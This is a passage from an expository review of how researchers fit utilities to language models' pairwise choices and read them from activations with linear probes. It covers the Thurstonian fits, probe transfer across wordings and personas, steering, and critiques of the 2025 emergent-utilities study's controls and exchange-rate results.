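# Transfer of Utility Probes across Question Formats, Topics and Prompts in Language Models

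## How is a utility fitted to a model's choices and read from its activations?

A utility probe is a linear function that uses a language model's activations, the vectors the model computes at each layer while processing text, to predict how strongly the model favours one option over others. To build one, researchers first ask the model to choose between many pairs of options and find the set of numbers, called fitted utilities, that best accounts for its choices. They then train the linear function to predict these utilities from the activations. In this literature, "prefer" means a stable tendency to pick one thing over another, which researchers can measure without settling whether the model wants anything.

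*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) set out the method for language models and tried both stages, fitting a utility to a model's choices and training a probe to read it from the model's activations. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) reused the first stage and focused on the second. It studied Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B, whose weights are public, so outsiders can record their activations. Whether a probe trained on one way of asking questions still works on another depends a good deal on details of the pipeline.

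### From choices to numbers

Researchers fit a utility to a model's answers to forced-choice questions, which show two options and require the model to pick one. The options in the 2025 study are short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". The prompt lists them as Option A and Option B, asks which state of the world the model would prefer, and allows only a single letter in reply. Gilg and colleagues use tasks as the options: ordinary user requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. Their prompt tells the model to choose one of two tasks and then complete it, so the model has to act on its choice rather than only state a preference.

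A language model samples each piece of text from probabilities it computes, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Mazeika and colleagues therefore collect ten answers with the options in one order and ten with the order reversed. If the model picks the kayak in 16 of the 20 answers, its recorded preference for it is 0.8.

The reversal matters because models sometimes answer by position. Mazeika and colleagues offered OpenAI's GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" whichever came first. Averaging over both orders gives an even split. When they raised the sum to $10,000, the model chose the money in both orders, and when they cut it to $1,000, it chose the car in both. They interpret the constant "A" as an expression of indifference, but others dispute this. Gilg and colleagues use fewer queries by showing each pair in one random order. This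 cancels a position bias across thousands of pairs, but not within any single pair.

Next comes the choice model. Both groups use a Thurstonian model, which gives each option a normally distributed utility instead of a single fixed value. Option x has a mean μx and a variance σx². On each occasion the model behaves as if it drew one value for x and one for y, independently, and picked the larger. The difference between two independent normal variables is itself normal, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy², so the probability of picking x is

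P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal: Φ(0) is 0.5, and Φ climbs towards 1 as its argument grows.

If two options have mean utilities of 1.0 and 0.2 and variances of 0.5 each, the gap between the means is 0.8 and the square root of the summed variances is 1. Φ(0.8) is about 0.79, so the model should pick the first option roughly four times in five. Higher variances move choice probabilities closer to 0.5, so raising each variance to 2 with the same means lowers the argument of Φ to 0.4 and the probability to about 0.66.

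Fitting runs this formula backwards. The researcher knows the choices and wants the means and variances. A computer starts from arbitrary values, works out the probability of each recorded choice, and adjusts the values until the whole record becomes as probable as it can. For a pair where the model picked x in k of n answers, and the formula gives x the probability p, the quantity to maximise is

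k ln p + (n − k) ln(1 − p)

summed over all pairs. The 16-out-of-20 pair pulls its two options towards a gap of a little over 0.8, but each option also appears in other pairs that pull elsewhere, and the fit is the best compromise among them.

The fitted utilities may match the model's choices poorly. If a model picks x over y, y over z, and z over x, no assignment of numbers reproduces all three choices. Researchers therefore test the fit on pairs that were not used to produce it. In experiments by Mazeika and colleagues, a simulated responder that chose at random scored 50.3% on this test, close to the 50% expected by chance. The Bradley–Terry model is a simpler alternative that gives each option one number u and no variance, and sets P(x over y) = 1/(1 + exp(−(ux − uy))).

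### Which pairs to ask about

The 2025 study had 500 outcomes, which form 124,750 pairs. Asking about every pair 20 times would take about 2.5 million queries, most of them wasted. If a pair's gap is 3 in units of its noise, the model picks the better option 99.9% of the time. If the gap is 4, it does so more than 99.99% of the time, and 20 answers are too few to distinguish the two gaps. A pair close to even is far more informative, because a small change in the gap noticeably changes how the answers split.

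Mazeika and colleagues exploit this with an active selection procedure:

1. Compare every outcome with two randomly chosen others and fit a first, rough set of utilities.
2. Among the pairs not yet asked, find those whose fitted means lie close together (the lowest 10% of gaps) and whose outcomes have so far had few comparisons (the lowest 20%).
3. Put up to 500 of these to the model, topping up with random pairs if too few qualify.
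4. Refit, and go back to step 2.

For 500 outcomes, the default budget is 8,965 pairs, about 7% of the total, to estimate 1,000 parameters (a mean and a variance for each outcome). The fit must be tested on different pairs. Mazeika and colleagues draw these at random, since deliberately close pairs would make the test much harder than the typical comparison.

The 2026 work uses the same algorithm. An earlier write-up of that project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, reports about 15 comparisons per task for 10,000 tasks. Three repeat runs with different random seeds produced utilities that correlated at 0.94 with the originals. This correlation is high, but it means that some of a probe's prediction error comes from noise in the utilities themselves. Sainath, in *Convergent Demographic Utility Hierarchies*, also fitted Thurstonian utilities to choices among demographic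 groups and then looked for a linear direction inside the models.

### What the numbers mean

A fitted utility has no natural zero and no natural unit. Add 5 to every mean and each gap stays the same, so every predicted probability does too. Multiply every mean by 10 and every variance by 100, and the ratio inside Φ is again unchanged: the example above becomes means of 10 and 2 with variances of 50 each, and the answer is still Φ(0.8). Utilities are therefore fixed only up to shift and scale. (Some versions, including the one in the earlier write-up, use the shorter formula Φ(μA − μB), which makes the noise in a comparison the unit of measurement and leaves only the shift free.)

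The fitted utilities contain more information than a ranking, because the choice probabilities determine the relative sizes of the gaps between them. If we knew only which option the model preferred in each pair, any numbers in the same order would fit equally well, and a gap of 0.1 would mean the same as a gap of 10.

A utility of 1.2 in one fit cannot be compared directly with a utility of 1.2 in another, so Gilg and colleagues rescale each set of utilities to the same mean and spread before they compare average utilities across the characters their models play.

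### From activations to a predicted utility

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a vector for every token, adds something to it, and passes the result to the next layer. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers and each vector has 5,376 entries, so a short prompt produces millions of numbers, and anyone building a probe has to choose which ones to read.

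Gilg and colleagues read the activations at a token on the boundary between the user's message and the model's reply. A token's vector can draw on everything before it, so by this point the model has processed the whole task. On Gemma they use the marker that closes the user's turn. Two other boundary tokens did almost as well, and an average over the words of the task did visibly worse. On Qwen they use the last token before the reply.

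Probes are trained at many layers, and the one that does best on held-out data is kept. In Gemma, a probe at layer 2 already reaches a correlation of about 0.6 with the utilities. Accuracy then rises to a broad plateau around layers 26 to 35, and most of the Gemma results use layer 32.

The activations come from prompts that each contain a single task. The pairs are used only to fit the utilities. To predict a choice, the probe scores each option separately, and the scores are then compared. The probe therefore cannot learn a tendency to answer "A", except to the extent that this tendency has affected the fitted utilities.

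The probe itself is one line of algebra. For an activation vector x, the predicted utility is

μ̂ = w · x + b

with one weight in w for each entry of x, and a constant b. Training on Gemma has to find 5,376 weights from 4,000 tasks. With more unknowns than examples, ordinary least squares can usually match the training utilities perfectly and learn nothing of use. Ridge regularisation adds a penalty on large weights, so the training minimises

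Σ (μᵢ − w · xᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖²

where α sets the strength of the penalty. A large α forces the probe to spread its reliance over patterns that recur across many tasks. Gilg and colleagues chose α on 1,000 further tasks and kept another 1,000 for the final test, with utilities from a separate run of choices. The exact value hardly mattered: over a roughly twentyfold range of α, the correlation at layer 32 stayed between 0.862 and 0.870.

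The weight vector w is also a direction in activation space. The predicted utility rises when the activations move along w and falls when they move the opposite way. Gilg and colleagues call w the preference vector, and it is called the "preference direction" in the sections that follow.

Mazeika and colleagues built slightly different probes, which predict a variance as well as a mean for each outcome. They judge these probes by how well the predicted utilities account for the model's choices, so the two groups report different scores.

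### Two scores and what they miss

The Pearson correlation, written r, measures how closely the relation between two lists of numbers follows a straight line. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Adding a constant to either list or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change r, so it suits quantities that have no fixed zero or unit. It is the main score in the 2026 work.

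Because correlation doesn't depend on scale, a probe can correlate perfectly with the utilities and still give the wrong choice probabilities. Suppose four tasks have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, measured in units of the noise in a comparison, and a probe predicts 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3. The correlation is 1, but the predicted gap of 0.1 implies that the model picks the better of two neighbouring tasks 54% of the time, when the true figure is 84%.

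Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model picks the option with the higher predicted utility. Random guessing scores 50%. The measure is easy to interpret, but it ignores the size of the utility gaps, so a mistake on a near tie counts as much as a mistake on a lopsided pair. It also depends heavily on which pairs are in the test. If the test counts individual picks, even the true utilities cannot reach 100%. On the pair with Φ(0.8), for example, the best possible predictions are right 79% of the time.

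A probe's correlation with the utilities can be high even when its pairwise accuracy is much lower. For example, half the tasks in a pool might be harmful, with utilities around −2, and half harmless, with utilities around +2, with a spread of 0.5 within each half. A probe that detects only harmfulness would correlate with the utilities at about 0.97, but its pairwise accuracy would be 75%, because it ranks every mixed pair correctly and is at chance on the rest. The probe in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* showed a smaller gap, with a correlation of 0.86 and a pairwise accuracy of 77%.

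We can't tell from either number what the probe is detecting. If a model tends to choose mathematics tasks, a probe that only detects mathematics will predict its utilities quite well. Gilg and colleagues therefore train a second probe to predict the same utilities from a separate text model's embeddings (vectors that summarize the text). This text-encoder baseline measures how well the content of the text alone predicts the utilities, and a probe's improvement over it is often more informative than the probe's raw score.

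### Four ways to change the question

The later sections test four kinds of change, and success means something different for each.

| What changes | Example | What a good result looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, labels or order | "Red" and "Blue" in place of "A" and "B" | The utilities stay where they were |
| Type of question, or its setting | A rating or an open answer in place of a choice | Another way of asking yields the same ranking |
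| Subject matter | Training on 13 topics and testing on a fourteenth | The probe ranks tasks of a kind it never met |
| Prompt or persona | "You hate cheese", or a character who enjoys cruelty | The utilities move and the probe follows them |

Any change in the utilities under new labels counts against the measurement. Mazeika and colleagues also tried translations, typing errors and rephrased questions for the same reason. They made a larger change when they varied the type of question. For instance, they asked the model which painting it would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum, without giving it a list, and checked whether its answer had the highest fitted utility.

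When a model is given a new persona (the character it plays, by default a helpful assistant), its utilities are expected to change, so a probe whose predictions stayed the same would be wrong. A new topic shares no options with the old one, so there are no old utilities to compare with the new ones, and only the probe can be tested.

### Agreement, transfer and steering

Three separate findings can sit behind a claim that preferences "generalise", and it is easy to slide from one to another.

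Behavioural agreement is a correlation between utilities fitted in one format and utilities fitted in another. It involves no activations at all.

Researchers test probe transfer by keeping the trained w and b fixed, applying the probe to activations from the new condition, and comparing its predictions with the model's choices in that condition.

To steer a model, a researcher adds a multiple of the preference direction to its activations while it processes the prompt, and checks whether its behaviour changes. Gilg and colleagues add the direction at the words of one task and subtract it at the words of the other, then count how often the model picks the task where they added it.

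A probe may fail to transfer even when the choices agree, because a model can make the same choices with differently arranged activations. In Gemma, for example, a probe trained on an early layer predicts utilities poorly from a late one, even though the utilities are the same for both layers. A change of format could similarly rearrange the activations without changing any choices.

A probe can also transfer between personas whose utilities disagree. When a prompt made Gemma play an evil character, its utilities correlated at −0.146 with those of the default assistant. The probe trained on the assistant still predicted the evil character's utilities, with a correlation of +0.243. This correlation is weak, explaining about 6% of the variance, but it is positive, whereas a probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences would produce a negative one.

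A probe that predicts utilities well does not necessarily steer choices well. The probe scored 0.946 at predicting utilities on Qwen, slightly better than its 0.874 on Gemma at the layer used for steering. Yet steering moved Qwen's probability of picking the boosted task by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma. The Qwen test was a pilot with ten pairs, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the small sample is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Conversely, the probe predicts utilities poorly for the evil character on Gemma, but steering with a direction learned from the assistant still shifts that character's choices by at least 0.81.

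Successful steering does not show whether the model ordinarily relies on the direction. When Gilg and colleagues removed the direction from Gemma's activations, the model made its usual choice on 98% to 99% of pairs. Removing a random direction changed the choices more. They favor the explanation that many other directions also carry the choice, so the model can do without this one, but they acknowledge that removing one of 5,376 directions may be too small a change to be informative.

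Bianco and Shiller (2026) made the same distinction when studying how Gemma-2-9B-it, a smaller and older Google model, handles options framed as causing pain or pleasure. They used linear probes to find where in the network that information is available, then separately intervened on the activations to test where it contributes to the decision.

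## What did the 2025 emergent-utilities study find inside the models?

Mazeika and colleagues claim that language models have value systems, and that these become more coherent as the models become more capable. Most of their evidence is behavioural. The evidence from the models' activations takes up one paragraph and two charts, and it barely changed between the February 2025 preprint and the version published later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The researchers found that linear probes predict the choices of a 70-billion-parameter model fairly well, but those of a 1-billion-parameter model barely better than chance.

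### Coherence and capability

The 500 outcomes range from trivial ("You receive a horse") to catastrophic ("An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation"). Mazeika and colleagues report 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models in their main text, but their appendix lists 28 open-source models. They mostly rank the models by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, so "scale" in their plots means exam performance more than size.

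Coherence improves with exam performance on three measures. The scores of the random responder, which only the conference version includes, are there for comparison:

| Measure | Random answers | GPT-4o | Correlation with MMLU across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence in a choice | 58.7% | 90.3% | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of fitted utilities on held-out pairs | 50.3% | 92.0% | 0.76 |
| Chance that three outcomes form a cycle | about 33% | about 2.5% | −0.79 (with the logarithm) |

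Confidence is the share of the 20 answers that went to the more popular option. Twenty tosses of a fair coin usually split unevenly and average 58.8% on this measure, so the random responder's 58.7% is about what a responder with no preferences would score. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples form a cycle (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A), which no set of utilities can reproduce.

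These results are hard to explain if a large model's forced choices are noise. The probe experiment matters because the results don't show where the ranking comes from or whether anything in the network corresponds to it.

### The probe experiment

In the ordinary fit, which they call nonparametric, Mazeika and colleagues choose whatever mean and variance for each outcome best fit the recorded choices, without using the outcome's text. In the "parametric" version, they give the model the text of one outcome at a time and compute the mean and variance as linear functions of the activations at some layer. They train these functions' weights on the same preference data and check how well the resulting utilities predict the model's choices between pairs. They don't specify which token's activations they use or whether they penalise large weights, and both omissions make the result harder to interpret.

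The accuracy score depends only on which outcome has the higher predicted mean, because in the Thurstonian formula the probability of picking x exceeds 0.5 exactly when μₓ is larger than μᵧ, whatever the variances are. Errors in a probe's predicted variances therefore don't affect its accuracy.

Probing requires access to activations, which rules out GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. The study has probe results for five open models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B from Meta, and Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B from Alibaba. One chart shows the accuracy of the best layer in each Llama model. According to Mazeika and colleagues, accuracy is near chance in smaller models and approaches that of the ordinary fitted utilities as size increases. The other shows test error by layer for the four larger models. Error falls with depth and is lower in the 70B and 72B models than in the 7B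 and 8B ones.

Neither version of the study gives the values behind its charts. The error axis in the layer chart runs from 0.15 to 0.45, which corresponds to accuracies between 55% and 85%. GPT-4o's fitted utilities reach 92.0% accuracy, but that is a different model, so readers can only use a graph to estimate the gap between the probe and the ordinary fit in the 70B model.

Mazeika and colleagues interpret the probes' failure on small models as a sign of "no clear linear encoding of utility". Part of the failure may have a simpler cause, which is that the weakest models choose the least consistently, so their choices are hard for any probe to predict. Even utilities fitted directly to these models' choices predict held-out choices only around 65% of the time, judging by where the axis of that plot begins. If Llama-3.2-1B is among these models, its probe could beat chance by perhaps 15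 points, compared with about 40 in a model as coherent as GPT-4o. The gap between the probe and the ordinary fit in each model would be more informative, but the study does not tabulate it.

### Held-out pairs, familiar outcomes

A probe's test score is hard to interpret without knowing which data were held out. Mazeika and colleagues state in the conference version that they held out random pairs, and they report no test on outcomes absent from training. They also could not have compared the probe with the ordinary fit on such a test, because an outcome that appears in no training pair has no fitted mean.

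Under the default budget, each outcome appears in about 36 pairs. If the test pair is the kayak and the horse, the probe's training data excludes that pair but includes about 36 others with the kayak and about 36 with the horse. To get the answer right, the probe only needs to have learned roughly where each outcome ranks.

Holding out pairs is a fair test of the ordinary fit, which is meant to show whether a single ranking can account for all the choices. The probe is also supposed to show that the ranking can be read from the activations, and holding out pairs doesn't test that if the probe can memorise 500 positions in the ranking.

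### Why a wide probe can fit any labels

A linear probe may well be able to fit the utilities even if the activations have nothing to do with utility. For example, suppose the activation vectors are (1, 0, 2) for the kayak and (0, 1, 1) for the horse. Weights of (5, −3, 0) give the two outcomes utilities of 5 and −3, and weights of (−3, 5, 0) swap those utilities. Some set of weights fits any pair of labels, because there are two equations and three unknowns.

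The general case works the same way. Stack the activation vectors of n outcomes into a matrix H with one row per outcome and d columns, and write the desired labels as a vector u. The probe has to solve

Hw = u

If d is at least n and no row of H is a linear combination of the others, a solution exists for every u. One solution is w = Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹u.

The activation vectors have 2,048 entries in Llama-3.2-1B, 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B, 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 8,192 in the two largest models. These numbers are all far above 500, the number of outcomes, so an unrestricted probe could reproduce the fitted utilities exactly in any of the five models. It would then match the ordinary fit on held-out pairs. It would do just as well with a fixed list of random numbers in place of each outcome's activations, because the activations would serve only to identify the outcomes.

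Researchers often use only linear probes to limit how much the probe can compute on its own. This precaution is much less effective when the activations have more dimensions than there are training examples.

### Does extra width explain the trend with size?

Probe accuracy could rise with model size even if larger models encode utility no better than smaller ones, because a larger model has more dimensions and so more possible probes to pick the best from.

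The simplest form of the objection doesn't fit the results. Llama-3.2-1B has four times as many dimensions as there are outcomes, so an unrestricted probe would have matched the model's fitted utilities, and extra width could not have reduced the error further. The fall in error from the early layers to the later ones also counts against the objection, because every layer of a given model has vectors of the same width.

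A subtler version survives. Probes are rarely unrestricted in practice: a penalty on large weights, or simply stopping the training early, favours solutions with small weights. The smallest weight vector that fits labels u exactly has squared length

uᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹u

and this quantity shrinks as the activation vectors of different outcomes become longer and more distinct from one another. Arbitrary labels are then easier to fit. Larger models may separate the 500 outcomes more widely, and so may later layers. If the probe reads the final token, for instance, that token is usually a full stop, and in the first layers its vector has had little chance to take up information from the words before it. Both trends could thus reflect how well the activations tell outcomes apart.

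Defenders of the study can reasonably answer that utility probes should improve with model size, but need not improve faster than other probes. Researchers generally expect larger models to have better representations, which is why probes for many properties improve with size.

That answer is good enough for the claim that utility can be read linearly from a 70B model, which holds even if many other properties can be read more easily there. It may not be enough for the claim that value systems emerge with scale, because a probe for something unrelated to value, such as whether an outcome mentions a country, might improve along the same curve. The utility result would then be another example of large models representing text well. Mazeika and colleagues did not compare their utility probes with probes for unrelated properties.

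The choice of layer is a smaller worry. The chart of the Llama models shows each model's highest test accuracy across layers, which favours larger models because they have more layers (80 in the 70B model and 16 in the 1B model). This bias is too small to matter much. With 1,000 test pairs and a true accuracy of 80%, the highest result from 80 independent layers would overstate the accuracy by about 3 points, and the highest from 16 by about 2. Neighbouring layers are highly correlated, so the actual effect would be smaller.

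### Two controls that would settle it

A more direct control is to hold out whole outcomes, training the probe only on pairs drawn from 400 of the 500 outcomes and testing it on pairs drawn from the other 100. A probe that relies on memorised positions would have none for the held-out outcomes, so it would score about 50%. The existing data would be enough, since roughly 5,700 of the 8,965 pairs would contain only training outcomes and roughly 360 would contain only held-out ones. Gilg and colleagues later tested their probes in this way.

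Random selection would still put similar outcomes in both the training and test sets. The list contains "You receive $10" and "You receive $500,000", and if a probe learned to recognise sums of money in training, it would easily handle another sum later. Holding out whole kinds of outcome is a stricter test.

A control with shuffled labels can test the objection about width. It randomly reassigns the fitted utilities among the outcomes, so that the kayak might get the asteroid's utility, and generates choices from them. A new probe is then trained on these choices and scored on held-out pairs, exactly as before. The new ranking is perfectly coherent but unrelated to what the outcomes mean, so any accuracy above 50% comes from memorising. Running this control on every model would show how much of the trend is due to capacity. The objection would be right if the shuffled score rose with the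 real one from 1B to 70B, and wrong if it stayed near 50% throughout.

The random responder in the conference version is a good control for the claim about coherence, but it cannot serve as a control for the probe. Its answers to different pairs are independent, so they contain no ranking for a probe to memorise, and even a probe with unlimited capacity would score 50% on new pairs.

Even if the probe passed both controls, it would still be unclear what it detects. More capable models have similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. If several models rank $500,000 above a coffee mug, a text-encoder baseline can probably predict a good part of the ranking too.

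### What the probes were not used for

Mazeika and colleagues trained and tested their probes only on choices from the standard question about which state of the world the model would prefer. They report results of the rewording, relabelling and translation checks for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, whose activations are not public, so no model has both a probe and evidence that its choices agree across wordings. The study therefore provides no evidence about probe transfer in the sense used here. It also has no steering experiment, though it mentions representation engineering, the family of methods that includes steering, as a direction for future work.

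Another of their experiments could have helped test what the probe reads. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to choose as a simulated assembly of US citizens would, which raised its agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6% on held-out questions. They describe this as rewriting the model's utilities. They had already probed the same model, so they could have run the old probe on the fine-tuned version. If the probe's predictions changed along with the model's choices, it was following something that changes with preferences, but if only the choices changed, it was probably reading the content of the text. Neither version of the paper reports such a test.

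Mazeika and colleagues drew slightly different conclusions from the same probe results in the two versions. In the preprint, they wrote that their findings suggest "genuine internal utilities", and in the conference version they dropped the word "genuine". The conference version is hardly more cautious overall, because they also added a claim to have established for the first time that language models have meaningful values in a decision-theoretic sense. They also added a page on limitations, none of which concerns the probes. The main limitation is that the question gives models no common starting point, so a model that believes cancer has already been cured may attach little utility to the news that it has been.

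### A forerunner from 2023

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, had already trained linear probes on a model's choices between pairs, and in one respect they tested them harder than the 2025 study did. They asked thirteen models, from 6 to 70 billion parameters, which of two words or phrases was "more positive", and recorded the activations for each option as it appeared in the question. Their probe is a Bradley–Terry model in which each option's score is a linear function of its activations, so they could train it on the choices without fitting utilities first. They used the model's own answers as labels for seven models and human labels for the other six, which were less able to give usable answers.

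Tang and colleagues trained probes on one of three datasets and tested them on another. The datasets were moral and immoral actions, positive and negative emotions, and pairs of integers in which the larger counted as more positive. Accuracy averaged 93% across all six combinations of training and test set. Memorising how items rank in one dataset would not help with another, so this result is better evidence of a general direction than a high score on held-out pairs from the same dataset. However, the wording of the question stayed the same throughout.

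It is less clear whether the direction reflects preference. A model can represent "happy" as more positive than "sad" without preferring either, and six of the thirteen probes were trained on labels that did not come from a model. The direction may instead represent the meaning of "positive", which would also explain why emotions and integers share it.

They found no significant correlation between probe accuracy and model size (0.19, p > 0.2). This suggests that a wider model doesn't automatically yield a better probe, though none of their thirteen models was as small as Llama-3.2-1B, where the 2025 probe failed. Accuracy was highest in the middle of the network, averaging 95% in layers between 30% and 60% of the way through and 84% in the rest. Gilg and colleagues found their plateau at a similar depth in Gemma, whereas Mazeika and colleagues describe error as falling with depth. The three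 teams probed different tokens in different prompts, so the disagreement may mean little.

Tang and colleagues built their probes to use where models decline to answer. Trained on the harmless sets and applied to pairs of countries, the probes for Mistral-7B ranked the European country above the African one in 65.6% of pairs. The model refuses to choose between these countries, so there are no choices to check this figure against. The 93% result shows that the probes carry over between harmless topics, but applying them to nationality, religion and politics is an extrapolation.

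## Do the fitted utilities survive rewording, relabelling and reordering?

A probe trained under one wording can work under another only if the model's choices stay roughly the same. The available evidence is behavioural and mixed. GPT-4o ranks outcomes in much the same order after many superficial changes to the question, but the utility gaps between outcomes can shrink by two thirds or more when the question explicitly states what is at stake. When two options have similar utilities, their position in the question can affect the model's choice more than their content does.

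### Five checks on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini

Mazeika and colleagues refitted the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini many times, changing one superficial feature of the question at a time:

- **Language.** They translated the questions and outcomes from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish.
- **Syntax.** They altered capital letters, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors.
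- **Phrasing.** They compared questions such as "Which option do you prefer?" and "Which of these choices would you select?"
- **Labels.** In place of A and B they used C and D, X and Y, 1 and 2, One and Two, Red and Blue, or Alpha and Beta.
- **Preceding text.** They put the question after material from SWE-bench, a benchmark that asks models to fix bugs in real software.

For each kind of change, they correlated the mean utilities between every pair of versions. They present the results as heatmaps and describe the correlations as high throughout.

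They also tracked GPT-4o-mini's utilities for seven outcomes through ten stages of a lengthening software log. The utilities drifted with slopes between −0.06 and 0.07. If these slopes are per stage, the utility that changed most moved by about 0.6 from the first stage to the last, on a scale from roughly −3 to 3. That drift is small, but a software log is fairly neutral context for a question about values. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) tests deployment contexts that might matter more.

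Each heatmap includes a row of randomly generated utilities as a baseline. This baseline is easy to beat, since random utilities should correlate with the real ones at about zero. Repeating the same format is a stricter comparison, because it measures how much of any disagreement is ordinary noise. The temperature check comes close to this. Mean utilities correlated above 0.99 across settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's sampling is. Noise therefore explains very little, and a correlation of 0.9 between two sets of labels would indicate a real change.

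All five checks measure behavioural agreement, not probe transfer.

### What a high correlation can miss

Easy cases push up the correlation between formats, because any sensible respondent will put the asteroid strike near the bottom under every wording. Suppose each outcome has a stable utility, with a standard deviation of 1 across outcomes, and each format adds an independent shift to each outcome's utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Utilities from two formats then correlate at 1/(1 + 0.04), or about 0.96. But if the stable utilities of two outcomes differ by only 0.2, each format has about a 24% chance of reversing their order.

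Because correlation ignores scale, it would also fail to detect a new wording that halved every gap between utilities. Such a change would not alter the ranking, but it would matter a great deal for the study's best-known results, which are exchange rates showing how many lives in one group the model treats as equal to one life in another.

To compute these, Mazeika and colleagues fit utilities to outcomes such as N people from a given country being saved from terminal illness, then fit a logarithmic curve for each group:

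U(N) = a + k ln N

If two groups share the same k, the value of one life in group X, measured in lives from a reference group, is

V = exp((a_X − a_ref) / k)

The ratio of lives grows exponentially with the utility gap, so modest gaps can produce large ratios. A gap of 1.8k corresponds to about six lives for one, and a gap of 0.5k to less than two for one.

### Spelling out who dies

One critic reran the study's released code on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and argued that the models may not be answering the question the researchers intended. The standard prompt doesn't specify that choosing one state of the world rules out the other. When the critic offered GPT-4o-mini a choice between saving one Muslim person who would otherwise die and receiving $30, it chose the money with 68% probability. Asked to explain a choice of this kind, the model wrote that the money would bring it a tangible benefit,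 while the rescue was too vague to assess. The critic thought the model was comparing two pieces of news, and that an unexpected $30 is bigger news than one more recovery from illness because people recover every day.

The critic then spelled out the consequences of each option, so the choice was between receiving no money while the person is saved and receiving $30 while the person dies. GPT-4o-mini now chose to save the person more than 99.9% of the time, whichever option came first.

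The same change greatly changed GPT-4o's exchange rates. The first two columns of figures below give the value of one life relative to the reference group. The last column, calculated from them assuming a shared k, gives the share of the utility gap that remained.

| Group (reference) | Original wording | Explicit wording | Gap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria (Japan = 1) | 1.87 | 1.21 | 30% |
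| United States (Japan = 1) | 0.16 | 0.60 | 28% |
| Muslims (atheists = 1) | 1.6 | 1.3 | 56% |
| Christians (atheists = 1) | 0.17 | 0.73 | 18% |

The groups stayed in the same order, but the gaps between them mostly disappeared. Under the original wording, about six American lives were worth one Japanese life, and under the explicit wording fewer than two were. The logarithms of the two sets of exchange rates still correlate at more than 0.99 across the three countries, so a correlation would not have revealed this change. Three points can't establish much, but they show how the study's robustness checks and the critic's reruns could both be correct.

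The table doesn't show why the gaps shrank. Nationality may affect the model's choices less when the deaths are explicit. Alternatively, the number of lives may affect them more, which would raise k and so pull every exchange rate towards 1. The two country gaps shrank by almost the same proportion, which fits the second explanation, but the two religion gaps did not.

The study's first author replied that the question was meant to be about news, judged against an assumed baseline, and that stating the deaths describes a different state of the world, so the utilities should be expected to differ. He added that a milder clarification, that the people "would otherwise die", left the magnitudes much the same. The critic answered that if the question is about news, the results shouldn't be described as the value the model places on lives. For example, learning that someone in the United States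 has been cured of malaria is partly bad news, because it suggests an outbreak.

The explicit prompt changes the meaning, so it is a poor test of whether utilities survive rewording alone. But if the original prompt measures reactions to news, the utilities fitted to it are weak evidence about how a model would trade one life against another, and a probe trained on them has the same ambiguity. The explicit prompt is also hard to use with a probe that reads one option at a time, because each option mentions the fate of the people in the other, so its text changes from pair to pair.

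### Survey answers and the layout of the page

Answers to opinion surveys can be less stable than the 2025 checks suggest. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put 180 questions from international surveys to five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They reversed the answer scale, so that it ran from "Not at all important" to "Very important". Separately, they varied whether the model replied with a number or with the words of the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts in the models' answers were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the average answers of people in different countries.

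The comparison may understate the effect, because their measure weights each format's average answer by that format's share of the sample before subtracting. When the two formats have equal numbers of answers, the result is half the difference between the averages.

However, reversing the scale changes the order of the options, and Khan and colleagues report the effect of order, while Mazeika and colleagues average over both orders. A model that tends to choose the first option will rate everything as important in one order and unimportant in the other, and averaging would cancel this. The result is therefore a strong warning against studies that use a single order, but a weaker objection to one that uses both. The effect of switching between numbers and words is harder to dismiss, because averaging over both orders does not correct for it.

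In a second experiment, the models judged job applications. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, producing 600 pairs across six cultural dimensions. Changing the number of points on the rating scale (four, five or six) had effects between 0.03 and 0.09, significant at the 1% level for four of the six dimensions. Rating the two letters separately instead of comparing them had effects between 0.03 and 0.17, significant at that level for three. These effects are modest, but asking for reasons before the rating, or changing the role the model was told to play, sometimes had a much larger effect.

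### A "no preference" option

Khan and colleagues also reran the comparison of human lives across countries with a different answer format. They asked GPT-4o about every pair among 11 countries, three times in each order. One version used a four-point scale, on which the model had to lean towards one country, and the other used a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle.

On the four-point scale, GPT-4o produced a hierarchy of countries, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On the five-point scale it chose "No preference" for every pair, so every country scored exactly 0.50. Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings and did not compute exchange rates, so they reproduced the qualitative finding but not its size.

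They conclude that the hierarchy is largely a product of forced choice. A milder interpretation fits the same answers. Suppose the model has a utility for each country's outcome, but reports a preference only when the gap exceeds some threshold t:

answer "No preference" when |μx − μy| < t

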